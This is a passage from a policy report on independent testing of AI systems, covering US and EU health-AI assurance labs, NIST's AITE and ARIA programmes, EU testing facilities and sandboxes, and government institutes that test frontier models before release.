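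CHAI also faced practical problems. When about 80 people from member organisations met in October 2024 to discuss the laboratories, they were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would see the results. Meanwhile, Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, was telling reporters that two laboratories would open by the end of the year. CHAI also had to stop developers from choosing whichever laboratory gave the best score. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*, Anderson said he expected members to raise this concern.

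CHAI abandoned the network in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*) that the idea had been a mistake, because hospitals cared more about monitoring a product after they bought it than about testing it beforehand. One of the richest hospitals in the country was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that CHAI certified only two laboratories.

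The Trump administration attacked CHAI later, in October 2025, when two senior health officials accused it of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI. The timing suggests that weak demand hurt the plan more than the officials did, although Anderson has an interest in presenting the change as a response to customers.

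Anderson's explanation also leaves out the limits of monitoring, which can reveal that a product is failing only after it has affected patients. A small hospital may never see enough patients from one group to notice. The American Heart Association is now building a smaller laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to test software that predicts heart disease. CHAI was publishing guides to AI governance in 2026. In Europe, TEF-Health offers developers publicly supported testing.

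In March 2026, NIH (2026) and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, recommended that NIH set up its own laboratory to develop benchmarks, testing methods and guidance with biomedical researchers. The laboratory would mainly help those researchers rather than judge commercial products for hospitals.

### MIDRC's money and users in 2026

MIDRC has depended on federal contracts. The University of Chicago received $9.8 million for the year beginning in August 2021, according to NIH's *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC)for Rapid Response to COVID-19 Pandemic*. NIH's *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) Year 3* lists an award of $15 million. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, has also contributed.

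In 2026 NIH was looking into how to keep MIDRC going. In February it asked for information about sustaining MIDRC's operations (*MIDRC Sustainment of Operations & Maintenance*, 2026), and in May it invited organisations that could support research with the collection to come forward (*NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center*, 2026). NIH did not promise a contract in either notice. By June, MIDRC had won a grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, to add scans from two sites abroad.

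Kinahan suggests that testing developers' software could help sustain MIDRC, presumably through fees. Developers might pay if a good result sped up FDA clearance. They would have less reason to pay if the FDA stopped reviewing some of these products before sale, the change NCHR opposes.

In 2023 MIDRC reported that its open collection had 522 registered users and almost 190,000 downloads in a month. There is less public evidence that the hidden scans are being used. MIDRC planned to take the runner-up in its competition through a mock FDA application, and in June 2026 its home page still described what the hidden scans "can" do for industry and regulators. If few developers use the hidden scans, they will do little for patients while still costing money to maintain.

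### Privacy, old scans and repeated tests

MIDRC argues that the public should now benefit from a scan, since the patient has already benefited and the hospital has been paid. American hospitals can generally share records without each patient's consent once they have removed identifying details. Karargyris and colleagues warn that people may still object when they find out.

Removing a name does not always make a scan anonymous. A detailed head scan, for instance, can contain enough information to reconstruct the face. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that it is generally unclear what level of de-identification is safe. Fairness testing makes it harder to keep patients anonymous because it requires each patient's race, age and sex. If a hospital's batch includes only one American Indian woman over 85, someone who knows her might recognise her record.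 Keeping such records in the hidden collection offers some protection, but researchers also need them in the open one.

Scans also go out of date. MIDRC began with COVID, and its X-rays from 2020 come from unvaccinated patients with early forms of the virus. Hospitals also replace their scanners, and the people they treat change, so a system could do well on old scans but badly on current patients. MIDRC is now moving towards cancer and other chronic diseases, but new scans take time to process. Of the 567,397 studies it had received by February 2025, two thirds were still going through quality checks and harmonisation.

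Repeated testing makes even new scans a less reliable test, because every score gives the developer a little information about them. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of its software, all with a true sensitivity of 85%, and MIDRC tests each on scans from 200 sick patients. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best is likely to score nearly 90% by chance, and the company could then advertise an improvement that does not exist.

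MIDRC can limit this by drawing a new sample for each test, and its competition allowed each team only three final submissions. MIDRC could also tell the FDA how many versions a company had tried. PhysioNet's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, for another series of medical competitions, says the organisers will not release test data even after a competition ends. MIDRC did release its 814 X-rays, which lets other researchers check the results but means nobody can use those X-rays as a hidden test again.

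## American testbeds built for AI

In January 2022 Tina Huang, a policy programme manager at Stanford University's AI institute, proposed a federal testbed for all the AI systems that government agencies buy to serve the public. Several American agencies have since built or paid for AI testbeds, but mostly for purposes other than testing those systems.

### A testbed for what agencies buy

Huang (2022) pointed out in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* that agencies were already using AI systems. The Social Security Administration, for example, used software to identify people who probably qualified for benefits. Huang worried that a system could work well where its developer had tested it and fail elsewhere. She cited FDA-approved software for detecting collapsed lungs that was highly accurate at one clinical site but less accurate at another with different patients.

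Under her plan, NIST would run the testbed, and an agency would send an information packet with each model. The packet would cover the model's purpose, its designer, the training data and how the designer got it, and the groups of people the model affects. It would also list the model's proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the agency wants to know. For example, a benefits office might want to find people in need but train its software on records of past claimants. People who never claimed would look as if they needed no help. A tester who knew about the proxy could check for this immediately, while one with only black-box access might never think to.

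Huang opposed a uniform test. A team of engineers, lawyers, economists, anthropologists and others would decide how to test each model and then write a report card. In it, the team would explain why it chose those tests, give the results, describe the model's effects on different groups and the ways it could fail, and recommend how to monitor it in use.

Tailored tests make sense for a government that buys both chatbots for park visitors and software for benefits offices. But they take time and specialists, and products that NIST has tested differently are hard to compare. Huang did not estimate the cost, or say whether the public would see the report cards or whether an agency could still use a model that did badly.

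She suggested that some of the staff come from the General Services Administration's AI centre, whose mission is to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. They would know the agencies' needs, but they would also have a reason to hope for good results, like the Home Office with its face recognition software.

### The TEST AI Act

Under an existing law, published on FindLaw as *15 U.S.C. § 278h-1*, NIST's director "may establish testbeds" for trustworthy AI, so NIST did not need a new law to begin. The law also authorised up to $93.7 million for 2025 for these testbeds and NIST's other duties under the same section, but Congress has to provide the money separately.

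Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced a bill in October 2023 that would have turned this permission into a duty. Senator Luján's office (2023) gave reasons similar to Huang's, including biased data, attacks on AI systems and the need for expert evaluation. The Senate commerce committee approved a rewritten version in July 2024. U.S. Congress' *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) contains both texts, and the second is much narrower. It describes a pilot programme that focuses on security weaknesses and ends after seven years. It would also have repealed NIST's existing permission, which could have left NIST with less explicit authority to run testbeds than before. The committee formally reported the bill to the Senate on 17 December 2024, but that Congress ended about two weeks later without passing it.

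Luján tried again in May 2025, introducing a new U.S. Senate bill with two Democrats and two Republicans. It would require NIST to work with the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories. They would use testbeds to find out whether they could develop good standards for measuring the AI systems that federal agencies use.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Latest day after the bill becomes law |
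|---|---|---|
| The Commerce and Energy departments agree to share staff and facilities | 180 days | 180 |
| Commerce sets up a working group of up to ten people | 90 days after the agreement | 270 |
| The group writes a strategy for the standards | One year after it is set up | 635 |
| NIST develops the testbeds | Two years | 730 |
| NIST reports to Congress | 180 days after the first demonstration | No fixed date |

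If every step took as long as the bill allows, NIST would have 95 days to turn the strategy into working testbeds.

The strategy would have to include standards for eight properties:

- reliability
- performance
- capability
- interpretability, or how well people can understand the reasons for a system's output
- security, including any tendency to leak data
- privacy
- data bias
- the limits of what a system is suitable for

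Including data bias helps anyone interested in fairness, since the 2024 version had no equivalent. But the bill does not explicitly require NIST to compare error rates between groups, and those rates can differ even when the training data are representative.

The bill would not require agencies to submit the systems they are buying, or to drop any that test badly. The Commerce Department would have to publish the strategy, while NIST would send its findings to Congress. Companies could have seats on the working group. The bill does not exclude people whose own products are being tested, whereas HUD's rules on conflicts of interest among housing testers are much stricter.

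The bill as introduced authorises no specific sum. NIST would instead tell Congress in its report what money and staff it needed to continue. Omitting a sum is defensible for a pilot, since nobody yet knows what such testbeds cost, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) gives no figure for the earlier version. But unless Congress provided extra money, NIST would have to pay for the pilot from the budget for its other work.

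The TEST AI Act went to the commerce committee on the day Luján introduced it, and it was still there in July 2026, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1633*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In February 2026, senators reintroduced a broader bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would set up testbeds at the national laboratories, mainly to speed up breakthroughs in AI, robotics and quantum computing. Its sponsors failed to attach it to the annual defence bill in 2024, amid objections from Ted Cruz and a few other Republican senators, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Cruz now chairs the commerce committee, which is also responsible for the TEST AI Act.

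### The National Science Foundation's planning grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, began its own programme in summer 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had directed NIST to work with NSF and the Department of Energy to make testing environments available. NSF offered planning grants of up to $100,000 a year for up to two years, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Launches Planning Grants for AI Test Platforms; Sethuraman Panchanathan Quoted*. The grants pay for researchers to form a team, collect preliminary data and design an extension to an existing testbed, but not for a finished testbed. Researchers can then apply for more funding.

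At the launch, NSF named security, safety, privacy and fairness among the risks that researchers could study, and said it wanted third-party evaluators to take part. NSF argued in its call for proposals, which NJIT's *Planning Grants to Create Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Ready Test Beds* excerpts, that developers too often deployed AI before anyone understood its effects on users, and that evaluations often used too few samples to support wider conclusions. Two fields that had concerned Huang, criminal justice and the allocation of public services, were among those NSF suggested, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Planning grants to create AI ready test beds* (2024).

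NSF announced the awards in 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order. The awards totalled just over $2 million, enough for about ten grants of the maximum size. NSF now presented the programme as a way to speed up American leadership in AI and help researchers bring their systems to market. The announcement still mentions evaluating reliability and performance, but it does not use the words "fairness" or "privacy". NSF cited the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as the source of its priorities. In the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks, as a NIST presentation (2026) shows.

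The projects may have changed less than the publicity about them, because researchers had to apply under the original call, by 13 November 2024. But a team that hopes for a larger grant later has good reason to stress what the current administration wants.

One award went to the University of Michigan for Mcity 2.0, a facility for research on automated vehicles. The university will extend it so that researchers can test an algorithm in a complete driving scenario, with other vehicles, people and road infrastructure. Testing one component can miss problems that appear only in the whole system. Software that recognises pedestrians in 99% of photographs may recognise them too late for the car to brake. The project will also cover services such as robotaxis and delivery drones.

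The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, leads TRACE (Test Bed for Disaster Resilience Auditing and Crisis Evaluation), a project that will combine AI with robots, sensors and live data to help cities respond to wildfires, earthquakes and storms. A testbed like this could be used to test fairness, for instance by checking whether the software overlooks damage in neighbourhoods with few sensors. NSF's description is mostly about making emergency responses faster and better informed, despite the word "auditing" in the project's name.

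Other grants went to projects on wireless networks in Harlem and farming at Cornell University. All four projects can provide more realistic tests than a laboratory. They are now mainly places for researchers to improve their own AI, though an outside evaluator might one day use them to test a company's product.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the approach of its face recognition tests to many other kinds of AI. As in those tests, developers submit models for NIST to run on hidden data, but in AITE other organisations can supply a task and the data for it, provided that nobody else has access to the data. Those organisations then learn how well leading models do the task without having to run a test themselves.

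A government agency could use this to get some of what Huang wanted. It could submit records from its own benefits office. The test would then match the intended use, and the scores would be comparable because NIST would give every model the same test. But in its road map for AITE, NIST (2026) says that it will accept very few new tests and models in the first of four phases, and that it will choose the early data providers by how easy and useful their tests would be to add. It eventually hopes to have hundreds of tests.

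NIST says it will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and publish each model's name, score and margin of uncertainty on a public leaderboard. Developers therefore cannot withhold a bad score after seeing it. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, both the models and the data are protected as "controlled unclassified information", the government's category for sensitive material that is not secret.

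The first three tests use images. In one, the model receives an image of part of a measurement from a quantum dot device, a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. The model gives the probabilities that the image shows no dot, one dot or two. In another, it receives a picture of DNA sequencing data and a list of genetic variants, and determines whether the whole list is correct. In the third, it determines whether three frames from a video show a public safety event.

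Evaluations were due to begin in August 2026. That month, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one model, an open-source system from autumn 2025 that NIST calls "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better. The last column gives the score a model could get without using the images, calculated from NIST's scoring rules.

| Test | Trials | Example Model 1 | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
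| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 | 0.22 or lower |
| Genetic variants | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

In NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the genetics score is the average of two error rates: how often the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and how often it rejects a correct list. A model that accepted every list would have error rates of 100% and 0%, for a score of 0.50. Example Model 1 did worse than that, and with 10,000 trials the difference is too large to be chance. It would have scored 0.44 if it had given the opposite answer every time. NIST deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome, but difficulty alone should only push a model towards 0.50.

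For the quantum test, NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) describes a score based on squared errors. If the right answer is one dot and the model gives each possibility a probability of one third, its score is:

((1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 = 0.22

Example Model 1 scored worse, but it may still have learned something from the images, because this method heavily penalises confident wrong answers. A model that was always certain and right 60% of the time would also score about 0.27.

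The public safety score is harder to interpret. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that a real event is happening 1% of the time. The score is then:

miss rate + β × false alarm rate, where β = (20 / 1) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 1,980

With 3,000 trials, one false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST applied this formula, Example Model 1 must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events.

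That is a good result, but many emergency services would not choose this scoring method. A model that caught every event but raised two false alarms would score worse than one that always answered no. A fire service might accept dozens of false alarms to avoid missing one fire. Huang's team would have had to ask the agency which mistake was worse, while NIST's leaderboard uses the same weights for everyone.

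The test is also easier than the real job in one respect, because NIST gives the model frames from the start, middle and end of any event. A system in use would have to find those moments in hours of ordinary footage. The videos are scripted, so real emergencies may look different. NIST warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on new data.

The first three AITE tests measure how accurately a model performs a specialised task, not whether it behaves dangerously. None of the test plans requires separate error rates by demographic group. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), however, described AITE as focused on safety and linked it to the Trump administration's agreements with companies to test frontier models.

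### ARIA and the effects on users

NIST designed an earlier programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), to measure more than accuracy. Its pilot, launched in 2024, was meant to combine ordinary model testing with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and field tests with people using the system as they normally would. Field tests can reveal problems that testing on a set of images cannot, such as users trusting a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

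In March 2026 NIST described ARIA as a source of resources that help organisations evaluate their own systems and decide whether the effects of using them are good or bad. By this description, ARIA mainly provides methods, which could make a developer's own testing much better but would not make it independent.

### A testbed for the electricity grid

The Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory opened the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026 for AI that helps plan and run energy systems. Users upload a model and test it with various attacks to find out how easily someone could make it behave unsafely or reveal private data. The results show which of several models is most resistant to attack and by how much, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Electric utilities, grid operators, technology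 vendors, AI companies and researchers can use the testbed.

The independence of such a test depends on who uploads the model. A utility choosing between two forecasting systems could test both independently by attacking them before buying either, if the vendors gave it copies. A vendor could also run the same attacks on its own system and fix what it found. Private testing also makes the grid safer, but the department's announcement does not promise to publish any results.

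### Who can use them to judge a commercial product

AITE is the strongest of these programmes for testing commercial systems independently, because NIST runs the tests, hides the test data and publishes the scores. Its main weakness is that participation is voluntary. A company that expects a bad score can stay away, and one that keeps its model's weights secret may not want to give NIST a copy. NIST also plans to include open-source models, which should be easier to cover because anyone can download them.

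Agencies could reduce this weakness when they buy AI. An agency could submit its own data to AITE, consider only bids from companies that let NIST test their models on that data, and see the results before signing a contract. The Home Office did something similar when it compared bidders' face recognition algorithms in its own tests.

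## The European Union's testing facilities for AI

The European Union co-funds four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), where companies can test AI products on farms and production lines and in hospitals and cities before selling them. The networks have a combined budget of over €220 million, roughly a hundred times the value of the National Science Foundation's planning grants. Companies use the facilities as customers and keep the results.

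### Money and partners

Work on the facilities began on 1 January 2023 and is due to last five years. They officially launched that June with 128 partners from research, industry and public organisations, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions for healthcare, food, industry*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, puts each facility's budget at €40 million to €60 million. The Commission's *Final online information and matchmaking day for Digital Europe Programme (DIGITAL) calls* (2022) lists the planned EU grants.

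| Facility | What companies test there | Planned EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| agrifoodTEF | AI and robots for farming and food | €30 million |
| TEF-Health | AI and robots for healthcare | €30 million |
| AI-MATTERS | AI and robots for factories | €30 million |
| CitCom.ai | AI for energy, transport and city services | €20 million |

These grants come from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and cover half of the budgets. The other half can come from national or regional governments, the partners' own resources or other EU funds, so the EU may pay more than half.

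The grants pay for staff, equipment and software but not buildings, because the Commission wanted to extend existing sites. TEF-Health's *Impact*, a running count of its work, lists 35 institutions in eight member states that offer services in the network's public catalogue.

### What a test costs a small firm

Any company or research organisation based in the EU or an associated country can apply. The Commission rates technologies on a nine-step scale of readiness, from a basic idea to a product in normal use, and intends the facilities for steps 6 to 8. TEF-Health has also accepted products at step 4 in Portugal and step 5 in France, and it relies on firms to report which step their product has reached.

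According to TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, each country's partners draw up a price list. Large companies pay the full price, while small and medium-sized ones get a discount or pay nothing.

The discount is a subsidy, and EU law limits subsidies to companies because they can distort competition. The facilities therefore have to pass the public money on to their smaller customers and record how much each one gets. If a start-up pays €6,000 for a study with a list price of €30,000, it has received €24,000 in state aid, and the facility gives it a certificate for that amount. According to TEF-Health's *Eligibility declarations*, an applicant must be EU-owned, be able to pay whatever the discount does not cover, and confirm that it has not received more than €300,000 in such aid over the previous three financial years. This ceiling depends on the legal basis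 for the aid, and was €220,000 for one type of discount in Portugal.

Even a free test has a cost, since the firm pays for its own staff's time and usually for travel.

### One request, from application to report

In January 2026 France's Health Data Hub, a public body that gives researchers access to health data, offered to design and conduct validation studies for small firms through TEF-Health. A validation study checks whether a product works as intended outside the laboratory. The studies would be free, according to Health Data Hub's *TEF Health Call 2026* (2026).

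A firm applies by filling in a form and choosing services from TEF-Health's catalogue. TEF-Health checks that the firm is eligible and evaluates the application. In one call for applications, it gave up to 45 points out of 100 for how well the product suited TEF-Health's services, including up to 20 for whether the tests could move the product up the readiness scale. Up to 15 more points depended on the firm's budget and financial record.

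TEF-Health then matches the firm with an institution that can do the work. The two negotiate and sign a contract with a clause on intellectual property, and the institution carries out the study. Afterwards, both sides fill in an evaluation form and the firm receives its state aid certificate. The Commission and the national funders get periodic summaries covering many contracts.

The process TEF-Health describes has no step for publishing test results. TEF-Health tells applicants they can trust that "results stay with them", which suggests that the firm decides whether to share unfavourable ones.

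### What TEF-Health has delivered

TEF-Health reports 158 contracts with 100 organisations so far. Of the 98 organisations of known size, 95% are small or medium-sized. Only 23 contracts, about one in seven, were cross-border, although access to sites in other countries was one reason for building a European network.

If TEF-Health's total budget is between €40 million and €60 million, it works out to roughly €250,000 to €380,000 per contract. This measure is harsh because the project is unfinished and the money also pays for equipment and expertise that later customers can use. Still, it is a lot of public money per test, and demand would have to grow considerably to bring the figure down to the price of an ordinary study.

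TEF-Health also reports that products rose by an average of 0.9 steps on the readiness scale per contract. This rise is weak evidence of safety. TEF-Health gave extra points to applicants whose products seemed likely to move up, and some of those products would have done so without its help.

The count does not include how many products failed a test or what was wrong with them. TEF-Health will not give exact numbers by country either, because there are so few contracts that the figures could identify a customer.

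### How far the facilities are independent

In a launch press release, the software foundation FIWARE likened the facilities to Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests cars. The comparison is misleading because Euro NCAP publishes a star rating for each car so that buyers can compare models, and a carmaker cannot keep a poor rating private.

The facilities are more independent in how they measure. When the Health Data Hub runs a study, its own staff design and conduct it, and a start-up that pays nothing cannot threaten to pay a different tester instead. The Commission also wanted farmers, hospital staff and other users to help design the tests, which could stop a developer from choosing only easy conditions.

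The developer decides whether to ask for a test, which services to request and which version of the product to submit. The facilities also need customers. The Commission required each facility to plan how it would continue after EU funding ends, and free services are available only while that funding lasts. If a facility depends on fees from 2028 onward, it will have more reason to avoid upsetting a regular client.

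The facilities are a service for developers. TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026), a brochure for Belgian firms, describes their purpose as helping small companies turn AI into "market-ready offerings". The Commission has said that the facilities do not replace the bodies that certify products.

### Sandboxes and tests in real-world conditions

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include software for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed much of it.

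The Act requires every member state to set up or share a regulatory sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a sandbox as a controlled setting in which a developer can build and test an innovative system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. A TEF can supply the equipment and expertise for such a test. A company can also use a TEF outside a sandbox, without any regulator knowing.

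Countries have been slow to set up the sandboxes. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had one running and 16 countries had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the authority published guidance for other companies based on what it learned. Under draft rules from the same month, small firms would take part for free and authorities could charge larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

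At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the developer can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. Under Article 57, the report can become public only if both the developer and the authority agree.

A company can also test a high-risk system in real-world conditions without entering a sandbox. It needs the authority's approval for its plan and generally the informed consent of the people taking part. Tests are normally limited to six months. The Omnibus extended this option to medical devices and several other kinds of product. Each government can choose whether to allow such tests for machinery, which includes industrial robots. The company runs the tests itself under official supervision, so they are not independent.

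| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 August 2027 |
| EU-level sandbox | None | The Commission's AI Office may set one up |
| Real-world tests outside sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | In force, and now open to more products |
| Structures to test AI for authorities | 2 August 2026 | In force, with no deadline for choosing them |
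| Rules for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The facilities' funding is due to end in December 2027. Because of the delays, the rules for high-risk uses will by then have applied for only about four weeks, and those for AI in medical devices will still be seven months away. Unless the projects get more money, start-ups may lose their free tests when they need them most.

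The facilities also lack finished standards to test against. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's researchers have since updated, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published one relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

On 4 December 2026, member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, not only for AI (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles are part of a recommendation, and Divissenko (2026) notes in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that it is not binding.

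### Data for fairness tests

The Omnibus makes some fairness testing easier. European data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity and health, which a tester may need to compare error rates between groups. Developers of high-risk systems already had a limited exception for finding and correcting bias. The European Union has now extended it to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards.

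An outside tester may gain little from this exception, because one of its conditions is that other parties must not receive or access the data. On a strict reading, a company could check its own recruitment software for ethnic bias but could not pass the same records to a TEF for a second opinion. It might be able to share them if the TEF counted as working on the company's behalf, but the regulation does not make this clear. A tester with its own lawfully collected data would not have this problem.

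### Testing for the authorities

Article 84 of the Act comes closer to independent testing by requiring the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". The text, given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 84 AI Act Union AI testing support structures*, requires these bodies to provide independent technical or scientific advice when the Commission, the board of national AI regulators or a market surveillance authority requests it. They can also test products for market surveillance authorities, which are the national bodies that check products on sale.

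The customer is then the authority rather than the developer. The authority can choose to test a product already on the market, including one whose maker would never have volunteered it for testing.

In 2024 the Commission offered €1.5 million for a pilot to prepare for future EU facilities for testing AI. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* reproduces the call, which asked for testing procedures, trial tests of AI systems, training for officials and recommendations for a permanent facility. The EU and its members have committed almost 150 times as much to the four working networks that provide testing for developers, although a preparatory pilot would be expected to cost less.

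The structures will matter most once the high-risk rules apply, since until then authorities cannot enforce most of the requirements they would test systems against. Even then, Article 84 does not require anyone to publish the test results.

### Help for developers or public scrutiny

Supporters of the facilities argue, as in Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, that small firms often cannot afford realistic test sites or advice on regulation. If a start-up discovers in a test hospital that its robot blocks the corridor during an emergency, it can fix the fault before any patient is at risk. An inspector who buys the finished robot would find the same fault later, perhaps after an accident.

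Confidentiality probably makes firms more willing to use the facilities. A start-up that had to publish every failure might delay testing until it was sure of passing, or avoid the facility altogether, and any faults would stay in the product for longer. Spain's guidance also shows that the public can learn something from tests even when individual results remain private.

The first objection to relying on such tests is that developers who ask for help are probably more careful than those who do not. Volkswagen, for example, is unlikely to have brought its diesel cars to a voluntary facility to be tested for cheating. Marcelin warns that companies may also choose the most lenient sandboxes. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) objects to the AI Act more broadly, calling it a space for "perpetual experimentation" and arguing that this makes the rules less stable.

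The subsidy is also oddly targeted, because it mainly supports the private benefit of testing, a better product for the developer. Esposito and Zhang justify public funding by the benefits to people who did not pay for the test, such as the buyers, patients and rival firms that a published result would help.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different stages of a product's life. Private tests suit a prototype that is still changing. Once the product is on sale, the reasons for secrecy are weaker. A funder could then require firms that received free tests to disclose which versions a facility tested and what it measured. Without such a rule, a hospital can ask a seller for its TEF report but cannot tell whether the seller also has a less favorable one.

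## Government institutes that test frontier models

Companies also volunteer their frontier models for government testing, but these tests are done for the government, which decides what to look for. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before the public can use them. Both concentrate on security threats. AISI's parent department has said the institute will not focus on bias, and the White House has refused to publish the framework for its newest tests.

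### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and runs it within its science and technology department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with attracting technical staff despite paying less than companies. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

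AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access has been under threat. A developer could respond to an unwelcome finding by withholding its next model, which Volkswagen could not do with its cars.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its research. It reports on its website that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison is useful to policymakers because a developer can monitor or withdraw a closed model, but not one that people have already downloaded. AISI has also published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people.

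### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, part of NIST, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. They allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do other research with the companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses every question about weapons, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Experts from across the government can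 take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. NIST did not name the models or give results in the announcement. It described the agreements as a way to share information, encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily and keep the government informed. The evaluations are not intended for readers such as hospitals or schools choosing a model.

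Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* makes a good case for government testing. Microsoft argues that only governments have the security expertise to judge some risks, and it is hard to see how a company could assess whether a system would help someone build a weapon without knowing the secret details of that weapon. Microsoft will also develop testing frameworks, datasets and procedures with NIST. This could improve the tests, since Microsoft knows how its systems fail, but it also gives Microsoft a say in how the government tests those systems.

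CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. The British government has mixed roles too, because it hopes to benefit from products that its own institute tests. On the day it renamed AISI, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for ways to use AI in public services.

Politicians can also compromise a tester's independence. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But in November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

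### The unpublished American framework

A separate American process began with an executive order of 2 June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

1. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed a classified threshold.
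3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before anyone else.

On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the voluntary framework for these tests. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The subject was urgent because AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

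Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group complains that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House says participation is voluntary.

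The government produced 132 pages of records in mid-September. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework was revealed "very partly". The two sides also agreed that month on what the government would look for, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce the key documents.

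Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises a letter of 30 October in which the government gave its reasons for withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

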